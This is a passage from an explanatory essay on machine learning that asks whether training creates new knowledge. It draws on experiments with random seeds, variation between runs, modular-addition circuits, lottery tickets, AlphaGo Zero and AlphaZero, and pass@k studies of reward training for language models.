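| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
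| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

With 30 images, gradient training was far better than a random pick. The gap generally narrowed with more images, and Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles the earlier results. They tested three networks on two sets of images. SGD's lead shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six cases, but grew slightly in three of them between 300 and 600. With 600 images, it was still between 6.7 and 11.7 points. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were small and unlike those in ordinary use.

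The last column is the most relevant to whether training needs randomness. Full-batch training scored higher than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although the difference was often within the variation between runs. Any advantage gradient descent has over a random pick doesn't seem to come from batch noise.

Theory has moved in the same direction. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study what they call the "dumbest possible" rule, which draws a network at random from all those that fit the data. Nobody could run it in practice, but one can prove things about it. Suppose that the network has width W and depth D, and that a smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data. Then, with high probability, the share of new cases on which the randomly drawn network errs is at most about

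w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. The proof works because the small network has an enormous number of near-copies inside the large one, and these outnumber the networks that fit the examples but fail elsewhere.

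The result holds only if some small network explains the data. Drawing weights at random couldn't create a pattern if the labels had none. As of 2026, researchers still disagree about how much of generalisation comes from the network's design and how much from following gradients. Batch noise is a minor part of that dispute.

### Chance from a formula

Most of the "chance" in training isn't chance in the strict sense. Kim, Alber and colleagues, in *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law*, include the idea that machine learning systems are "non-deterministic and unpredictable" among the widespread assumptions they examine. The formula that turns a seed into random-looking numbers is called a pseudo-random generator. A very small one is

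next = (5 × previous + 3) mod 16

With the seed 7, the first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which is 6 modulo 16. The next numbers are 1, 8 and 11. To use these four numbers for dropout, a program could divide each by 16, which gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875, and switch off a unit whenever the result is below 0.5. It would switch off the first two units and keep the next two.

This generator is far too simple for real use. Its numbers alternate between even and odd, and after 16 steps it returns to 7 and repeats. Practical generators have much longer cycles and no pattern that matters for training, but they are just as predictable to anyone who knows the formula and the current state.

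In principle, therefore, repeating a training run with the same program, data and seed gives exactly the same result. In practice it often doesn't, because a graphics processor may add partial results in whatever order they finish. That order depends on tiny differences in timing, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change how the sum is rounded.

A rounding difference is harmless in a single sum, but training carries it into every later step. If it began at one part in 100 million and grew by 1% a step, it would be as large as the number itself after about 1,850 steps. It can also push a unit's sum from just below zero to just above, which switches on a gradient that had been zero. Moving a run to a different chip, or spreading it over a different number of machines, can also change the order of addition. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

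### What chance adds

The starting weights are the one random element that all the gradient-trained networks above retained, and they do need to differ from one another. If two units in a layer receive the same inputs and start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they give the same output, so they get the same gradient and change in the same way at every step (unless something like dropout treats them differently). They never learn different things, and a layer of a thousand such units is no more useful than a single unit. Random starting weights prevent this, but so would any sufficiently varied list of numbers, including one generated by a formula.

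Noise can also move training away from points where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall. If the loss is x² − y², a run that starts exactly at y = 0 moves toward x = 0 and stops there, although changing y in either direction would lower the loss. Any small change in y sets it moving again. Full-batch training seldom lands exactly on such a point, but it can spend a long time near one.

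Neither of these contributions puts knowledge into the network. A 32-bit seed can only select one of about 4.3 billion runs. Thirty-two bits would fill about nine weights at the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, so the seed cannot contain a way to recognise clothing or add numbers. Rounding differences and truly random numbers could add many more bits, but those bits carry no information about the task.

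A small choice can still strongly affect which of several solutions training reaches, and so how finished runs differ. In the modular addition networks of He and colleagues, the starting weights largely determined which frequencies the trained networks used, but the trigonometric method was the same in each case. The storage claim is therefore right that the random numbers carry no knowledge. The training claim loses little without its premise about chance. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with no random choices after the start, and training still produced weights that nobody had written and that worked on pictures outside the training set.

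## Do repeated training runs learn the same thing?

Researchers have trained the same network many times, varying only the random choices, to test whether what is new in a trained network comes from chance or from the data and the network's design. If it comes from chance, the runs should often end with different abilities or methods; otherwise they should differ only in details. The answer depends on what the researchers compare.

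### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that makes two runs differ. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every random choice fixed. Then they trained it again after altering one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. When training ended after 500 passes, the scores were 90.0% and 90.12%.

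They then did 100 runs with a one-bit change and compared them with sets of 100 runs in which other things varied. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average.

| What varied between runs | Spread of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in parallel arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
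| All the starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| All random choices together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Accuracy hardly varied, with each network getting about 10% of the images wrong. Any two networks gave different answers for about 10.6% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on at least 18%. These error and disagreement rates imply that at least 47% of each network's mistakes were on images that the other also got wrong.

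Changing one bit gives a network no information about cats or lorries. It has such a large effect because tiny differences grow during training, as rounding errors do. Summers and Dinneen found no such growth in linear models, which have no hidden layer between input and output, and changing one bit didn't alter any of those models' answers. The instability appeared when they added one hidden layer.

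Some of the spread in test scores between runs comes from which questions happen to be in the test, rather than from differences in ability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs each of two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set. The paper estimates that it would have been only 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions, so most of the spread came from the choice of questions. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in ability.

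### Equal scores, different grammar

Training runs can also differ greatly in ways that a standard test doesn't show. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions right and the same 526 wrong.

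McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On sentences with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies scored from 0.0% to 66.2%, averaging 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points. On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", paired with the false conclusion that the doctors saw the manager, their scores ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences, where the shortcut also fails, no copy scored above 4%.

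Guessing would score 50% on this test, so even the best copies had not mastered English grammar. Most copies usually followed the shortcut, but they differed in how far they departed from it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, which makes the choice among them essentially arbitrary. They expect that training examples covering more kinds of sentence, or a network with stronger built-in preferences, would reduce the variation. If so, the seed mattered so much here because the examples and the network's design did not determine which solution it would learn.

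### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Sometimes runs fall into two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. At many network sizes, some runs did well on the longer sums and others did badly, with few in between. The smallest networks never succeeded. Above a certain size, a successful group suddenly appeared, and its share of the runs then increased with network size.

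Zhao and colleagues think this explains some of the sudden "emergent" abilities reported in larger models. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The most common result changes from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump, a gradual improvement or no improvement, depending on the random seed.

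Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, replaced the last attention layer and the output weights with random numbers, and resumed training with 80 different sets of these numbers. The training text mixed news with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The results for the model with 0.5 billion weights depended strongly on the mixture:

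- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 runs scored near 0%.
- With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

A model with 1.5 billion weights did consistently well with only 10% MMLU questions. The split also remained when the researchers measured loss instead of counting right answers, so strict marking alone doesn't explain it.

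"Success" is a modest standard here, because guessing among four options scores 25%. The failed runs fell short mainly because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and all 80 runs started with most of their weights from one finished model. Even so, the experiment clearly shows that the data and the size of the network set the odds of success, and that the seed determines whether a particular run succeeds when those odds are neither very low nor very high.

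### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that language models trained from scratch turn out similar across runs. It covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of text, but the random seed changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

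Runs of the same model size reached similar accuracy on standard tests. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of them 410-million-weight models whose loss had spiked during training. The runs also learned in the same order. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 of 143,000 regardless of the seed, which is about when other researchers had found several known circuits forming in models of this family. The numbers inside the networks carried similar information about parts of speech, names and sentiment across runs.

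Individual answers matched much less well. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score κ is 1 when two runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Between runs, κ settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two runs would agree 25% of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Agreement was higher early in training, with κ at about 0.7 near step 1,000. One possible reason is that language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is, which would push every run towards the same answers.

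These models are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear that larger ones are always more consistent across training runs. The larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one, but the larger BERT model was much less consistent than the smaller one.

### Comparing networks from the inside

Networks with very different weights can compute the same thing, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose two networks each compute the absolute value of a number. Network A has two hidden units, with incoming weights 1 and −1. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output adds the two results. For the input −3, the units give 0 and 3, so the output is 3. Network B has the same units in the opposite order. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a network whose incoming weights are both zero, so it always outputs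 zero. Swapping B's units first makes the two networks identical, so averaging them changes nothing.

The units in a layer of 512 can be reordered in more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways without changing the network's output, so a direct comparison of weights can make similar networks look unrelated. Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that the weights of one image classifier can be gradually changed into those of another, separately trained one along a curved path where the loss stays low. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of some wide image classifiers and could then connect them by a straight path along which the loss barely changed. These results suggest that many solutions that look different are versions of one another.

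McCoy's copies of BERT are an exception. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who checked which of the 100 copies were connected by low-loss paths. The copies fell into separate basins, which almost exactly matched the split between copies that used grammar on the harder test and copies that relied on matching words. All the copies had started from the same BERT weights, so a different order of units is an unlikely explanation. The seed seems to have determined which of two real strategies each copy learned.

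In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim of sameness, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. One can test this with captioned photographs by comparing which photographs a vision model represents as similar with which captions a language model represents as similar. If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest neighbours have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its own caption, the overlap is 0.3.

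Critics dispute what such a score shows. Two models can both judge beaches to be similar to one another but reach that judgement in different ways. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that some studies found growing alignment in larger vision and language models, but object that researchers rarely say whether "similar" networks should share features, circuits or whole algorithms. They also note that other studies found different mechanisms even on simple mathematical tasks.

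If the hypothesis is right, it partly supports both sides. The networks would be converging on something that already exists in the world, which fits the claim that they only store knowledge. But what they learned would not depend on any particular set of examples, which is hard to reconcile with simple storage.

### Clock or pizza?

Modular addition allows a more exact comparison because researchers can often identify the method a network uses. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, with a penalty on long connections that made the wiring simple enough to draw. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights changed much of the wiring near the output, but the main groups of units mostly stayed in the same positions. Changing the seed altered the details more, but the networks still had a similar tree-like layout, usually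 with an odd number of groups whose outputs combined rather like votes. The paper shows drawings of a few networks and doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Zhong and colleagues found a larger difference, with some networks adding angles as a clock does and others using what they call the Pizza method, which works with the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The numbers 8 and 6 are at 240 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

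The method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 10 and 4, for example, is the centre, which lies on every line. The numbers 9 and 3 have the same midpoint but a different sum, so the midpoint alone doesn't determine the answer. Networks get round this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

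The network's design largely determined which method it learned. The Clock method has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero (every position gets equal weight) to normal. Networks with weak attention learned Pizza and those with strong attention learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock.

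Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, and many used neither in a clear form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the methods are nevertheless versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the possibilities to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second narrows them to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

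A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that each unit instead responds to an approximate shortlist, a set of numbers that are close together on one circle. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, so the shortlists differ. The right answer is the number with the most support across all the circles.

The scores that the two methods give to a candidate answer c on one circle show how both papers can be right:

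Clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to be added and θ is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores favour candidates near the right answer, which is the common pattern McCracken and colleagues describe. The extra factor in the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. For 10 and 4 it is cos 90°, which is zero, so this circle gives no information about their sum. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing this factor, but describing the overall strategy doesn't. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a standard search procedure, which programmers can implement with different ways of storing the list of places still to visit.

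A description can become too abstract to be informative, because at the highest level any two networks that add correctly are the same. The account of McCracken and colleagues is more specific. It would not fit a stored table of answers, and they used it to predict that the number of circles would grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which they confirmed in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain feed-forward networks. They could also replace units with simple wave formulas in networks of up to four layers, mostly without losing accuracy.

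Their account also makes the Pizza method look less novel, because its general strategy approximates a theorem that mathematicians have known for many centuries.

### Winning tickets

The runs may resemble each other because of what is already in a network before training. Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. It holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to suit the task, and which could learn the task about as well on its own. They looked for these "winning tickets" as follows:

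1. Train the whole network.
2. Remove the connections whose final weights are closest to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original starting values.
4. Train the small network that is left.

In experiments on small image classifiers, networks with connections removed could match the full network when trained from their original starting weights. They did worse when researchers gave them new random starting weights, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. To match the full network in larger models, later researchers generally had to return the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, rather than to their original values.

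On this view, training partly selects something that was already there. There is some support for this in modular addition, where He and colleagues found that the frequencies that started strongest within a unit tended to become dominant. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the three main circles in one of their Pizza networks were winning tickets, but they did not test this.

The lottery ticket hypothesis weakens the idea that training creates a method from nothing, but it doesn't support the view that the method was already in the network, because a winning ticket can't do the task until it is trained. In a stronger version of the hypothesis, some random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without any change to their weights. But even a small network with 1,000 connections has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, and nearly all of them are useless. Specifying one takes up to 1,000 bits,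 one for each connection to keep or remove. Those bits have to come from a search that tests subnetworks against the examples. They can't come from the random seed, because the same seed gives the same starting weights whatever the task.

Turing described learning as a search of this kind. In his example, a search through the numbers from 50 to 200, the answer (81) is among the candidates from the start, but someone still has to find it. Writers also select their sentences from all possible sequences of words, and we still say they create something. So we can't decide whether training creates a method just by asking whether it works by selection.

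### What the seed decides

The seed matters most when the data and the design allow several solutions that are about equally good. It largely determines the individual weights, the order of the units and the frequencies of the circles, and it affects the answers to borderline questions. When a network is barely large enough for a task, or has barely enough examples, the seed can also determine whether it acquires an ability at all. The data and the design determine which abilities a network can acquire, how likely a run is to acquire them, and usually which general method it uses.

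Whether a network follows grammar or merely matches words matters a great deal to its users, and the random seed helped determine which McCoy's copies did. This division therefore does not separate trivial features from important ones. But the random numbers contained no grammar, so the copies that used it must have drawn on what they had learned from text. The experiment supports the claim that chance helps select a network's method, but not the bolder claim that the method comes from chance.

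## Can learning from reward go beyond the examples?

Random numbers contain no grammar, but a process that tries things at random and keeps whatever works can still learn something. Turing's random search for the number 81 is a small example. Reinforcement learning applies this idea to neural networks. The network tries an action, and a program returns a score, called the reward. In the experiments so far, the training data supplied the right answers, such as the correct sum or the clean image. Here the network has no right answer to copy, so in principle it could find actions better than any its makers could have shown it.

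### Scores instead of answers

The training program makes actions that scored better than usual more likely and those that scored worse less likely. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers, and a checking program gives 1 to the only correct one and 0 to the others. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the words in the correct answer and lower the probability of the words in the wrong ones.

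If all four answers are wrong, each one's reward equals the average, so none is reinforced. A network can learn from a success only if it sometimes succeeds by luck, and much of the argument about language models concerns this limit.

### Variation and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge depends on "blind variation and selective retention". A process produces variations with no advance information about which will work, a test eliminates the failures, and the survivors last long enough to be varied again. Natural selection is the obvious model. It produced eyes well suited to the behaviour of light, although the mutations that led to them occurred regardless of whether they would improve vision.

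The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar view of science. According to *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024), he denied that people derive theories from observations. He thought they guess, perhaps on a hunch, and then use tests and criticism to get rid of bad guesses. A theory that survives is still provisional.

Being able to check a solution is different from having one, even when only one answer can pass the test. In Turing's example, only 81 meets the condition, so one can object that whoever chose the condition in a sense chose the answer, and that the test already contains the knowledge. But someone who knows how to check a completed Sudoku still has to solve the puzzle to fill in the grid.

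Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that even ordinary training resembles Popper's method, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos later refined it. They treat each setting of the weights as a hypothesis and draw four parallels:

- The network's design stays fixed during training, much as scientists take their telescopes for granted while testing a theory.
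- Training rejects a hypothesis when new weights give a lower average loss.
- The average covers many examples, so one faulty example can't overturn a hypothesis. Popper similarly required an effect that others could reproduce.
- Training tends to end with small weights, which resembles a scientist's preference for simple hypotheses.

Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge two important differences between training a network and doing science. A network usually trains on the same fixed data throughout, whereas scientists design new experiments to expose weaknesses in their theories. Training is also automatic rather than active and perhaps creative.

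Another difference is that SGD isn't blind. Campbell did not count a trial as blind if it used the direction of the previous error as a correction, and a gradient gives that direction. In the one-weight example, the program calculated that the weight should rise from 1 to 1.4, rather than trying both 0.6 and 1.4 and keeping the better one. SGD also doesn't really reject hypotheses, since it keeps the new weights even when a small batch has moved them the wrong way.

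Reinforcement learning is closer to what Campbell described, because the network tries actions at random and the reward selects among them. The trials are not completely blind, since they follow probabilities the network has already learned. Campbell thought that any such shortcut contains knowledge gained through earlier variation and selection, but a language model's shortcuts come mostly from text that people wrote.

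The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's account of knowledge but denies that current AI systems create explanations. According to Velthoven and Marcus, he thinks building AI that can do so would first require a breakthrough in philosophy, because nobody understands how people come up with explanations and criticise them. Velthoven and Marcus add that current AI learns by adjusting probabilities to fit observations, and that Popper rejected this view of learning. That criticism applies better to training on examples than to learning by trial and error. Even without creating explanations, a network can acquire a method that works, just as natural selection produced the eye without producing any explanation.

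### Go without human games

Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself, is the strongest case for the claim that training creates something new. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it won a match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which it also won, was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind reported that the network trained on human games had estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play that move.

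Imitation alone probably wouldn't have produced AlphaGo's move 37, because human players rarely make such moves. But AlphaGo was trained on human games and also searched through possible continuations before each move, so the move doesn't show how much training alone contributed.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with random weights and the rules of Go. For each position, its network produced a probability p for every legal move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program used these to explore possible continuations and produced better probabilities, π. When the game ended, the actual result z was known. Leaving out weight decay, training reduced

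(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part penalises wrong predictions. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, this part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is like the loss for a language model, with the search program's preferred moves in place of the next word. The network therefore learned from examples that came from its own games. As the network improved, the search produced better moves, which gave the network better examples.

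After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training, it found many standard sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and some unfamiliar variations. The claim that trained networks only store knowledge is based on the premise that people supplied the examples, but they supplied none to AlphaGo Zero.

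### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network, although the program had never seen a human game. People already knew these concepts, but the program's training data did not include them. Many became predictable around the point in training when its knowledge of openings developed quickly.

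In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not know. They looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another network on positions that illustrated it, and they counted it as novel if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

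Four grandmasters took part in the final test. They tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The gains suggest the network contained something even experts could learn from. But with so few puzzles, a gain of 6 points means only about one more correct answer. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles in the last part. The novelty filter also cannot rule out that some player had used the same idea before. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), refers to "machine-unique knowledge", a stronger claim than comparison with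 a collection of human games can support.

### Rules, reward and search

Supporters of the storage claim can reply that people still supplied everything that mattered. People invented chess, chose winning as the reward and wrote the search program. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue more generally that much recent progress in AI comes from adding external constraints. These constraints make a system more creative within a particular domain, but the understanding built into them comes from outside the system.

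In chess, though, the constraints contain very little understanding. The rules fit on a few pages and don't cover how to protect a king or when to give up a pawn. In principle they determine the best move in every position, since a powerful enough computer could check every line of play. But if that means the inventors of chess supplied AlphaZero's ideas, they also supplied every idea a grandmaster has ever had about the game. Crediting the inventors in this way again relies on the assumption Turing rejected.

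The reply does show how unusual games are, because a computer can play millions of games of chess and the rules always determine the result. Novels and political theories have no comparable test. AlphaZero also didn't choose to study chess, which matters to anyone who thinks creativity includes finding problems as well as solving them.

### Many attempts at one problem

A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reward training begins. For reasoning tasks, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes out its reasoning and a program checks the final answer or tests the code. This usually makes the model much more accurate, but it may only have become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve.

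Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

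In practice, researchers don't know p, so they generate n answers, count the correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one correct answer. If one answer out of four is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate is 0.5.

Reward training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model, the version before reward training, solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 1% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from 92% to 50%.

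Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model solved on two other mathematics tests at different stages of training with GRPO.

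| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training greatly improved the model's results with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved only about seven fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems than the original model after 150 steps, and it was briefly ahead on MATH500. It fell further behind with more training, which is hard to explain if training was steadily adding new abilities.

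By contrast, when a small model learned from reasoning that a stronger model had written out, its pass@k rose clearly above the base model's, even with many attempts. This result favours the storage claim, because the new abilities came from the stronger model's examples.

Yue and colleagues suggest that reward training works differently in Go than in language models because there are far more possible texts than possible moves. A language model without earlier training would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have little to learn from. Earlier training makes success possible, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already knows.

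### Lucky answers and unlikely words

Some base models may have reached correct answers by luck. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one to 23. On AIME, the base model had a sound solution to five of six such problems.

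Luck is much less of a concern in programming, where code must pass a series of tests. In one group of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed four problems that the base model had solved, but it also solved one that the base model had not, so the set of problems it could solve did not simply shrink. One problem is too few to show that it had acquired a new ability.

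The claim that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model also depends on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of a text are, on average, under a model. The base model's perplexity was no higher on the trained model's answers than on its own more typical ones. But this comparison used only two problems, and an average can hide a few crucial words that are very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives three words in a 1,000-word answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. The answer's perplexity is only about 2% higher than if those words were certain, but the base model is a billion times less likely to write it.

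### Problems the base model could not solve

Other researchers have found signs of new abilities. In 2025, a team at Nvidia introduced ProRL, a method that trains a model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They reported that their model could solve some problems that the base model could not, no matter how many attempts it had.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested a model throughout reward training on problems it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable, though the model increasingly failed other problems that it could once solve. But the base model might have solved some of the new ones in a second set of attempts, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. A further experiment avoids this difficulty. When training used only updates from the problems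 with the lowest success rates, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both sets of test problems. Updates from easier problems could lower it. The choice of training problems may therefore help explain why studies disagree.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) argues that reward training may have little to add if a model has already studied solutions to the same questions at an earlier stage. When the researchers applied reward training directly to a model that had received only general training on text, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. The higher pass@32 doesn't necessarily mean the model gained a new ability, because making an existing ability more reliable would also raise it. A model with a 1% success rate has only a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. The paper's explanation also doesn't easily fit the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, in which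 models went straight from general training to reward training.

Studies of reward training mostly favour the view that it brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A single random attempt was right 23.5% of the time, so the problems were not at the edge of its ability. But in another experiment, the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress had apparently stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored formatting, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

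### Old skills in new combinations

Reward training might also create an ability by combining skills that a model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training makes simple steps more reliable, which can produce long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 12% of the time. The model could already do every step before this training, but it would almost never have solved the whole problem in 256 attempts.

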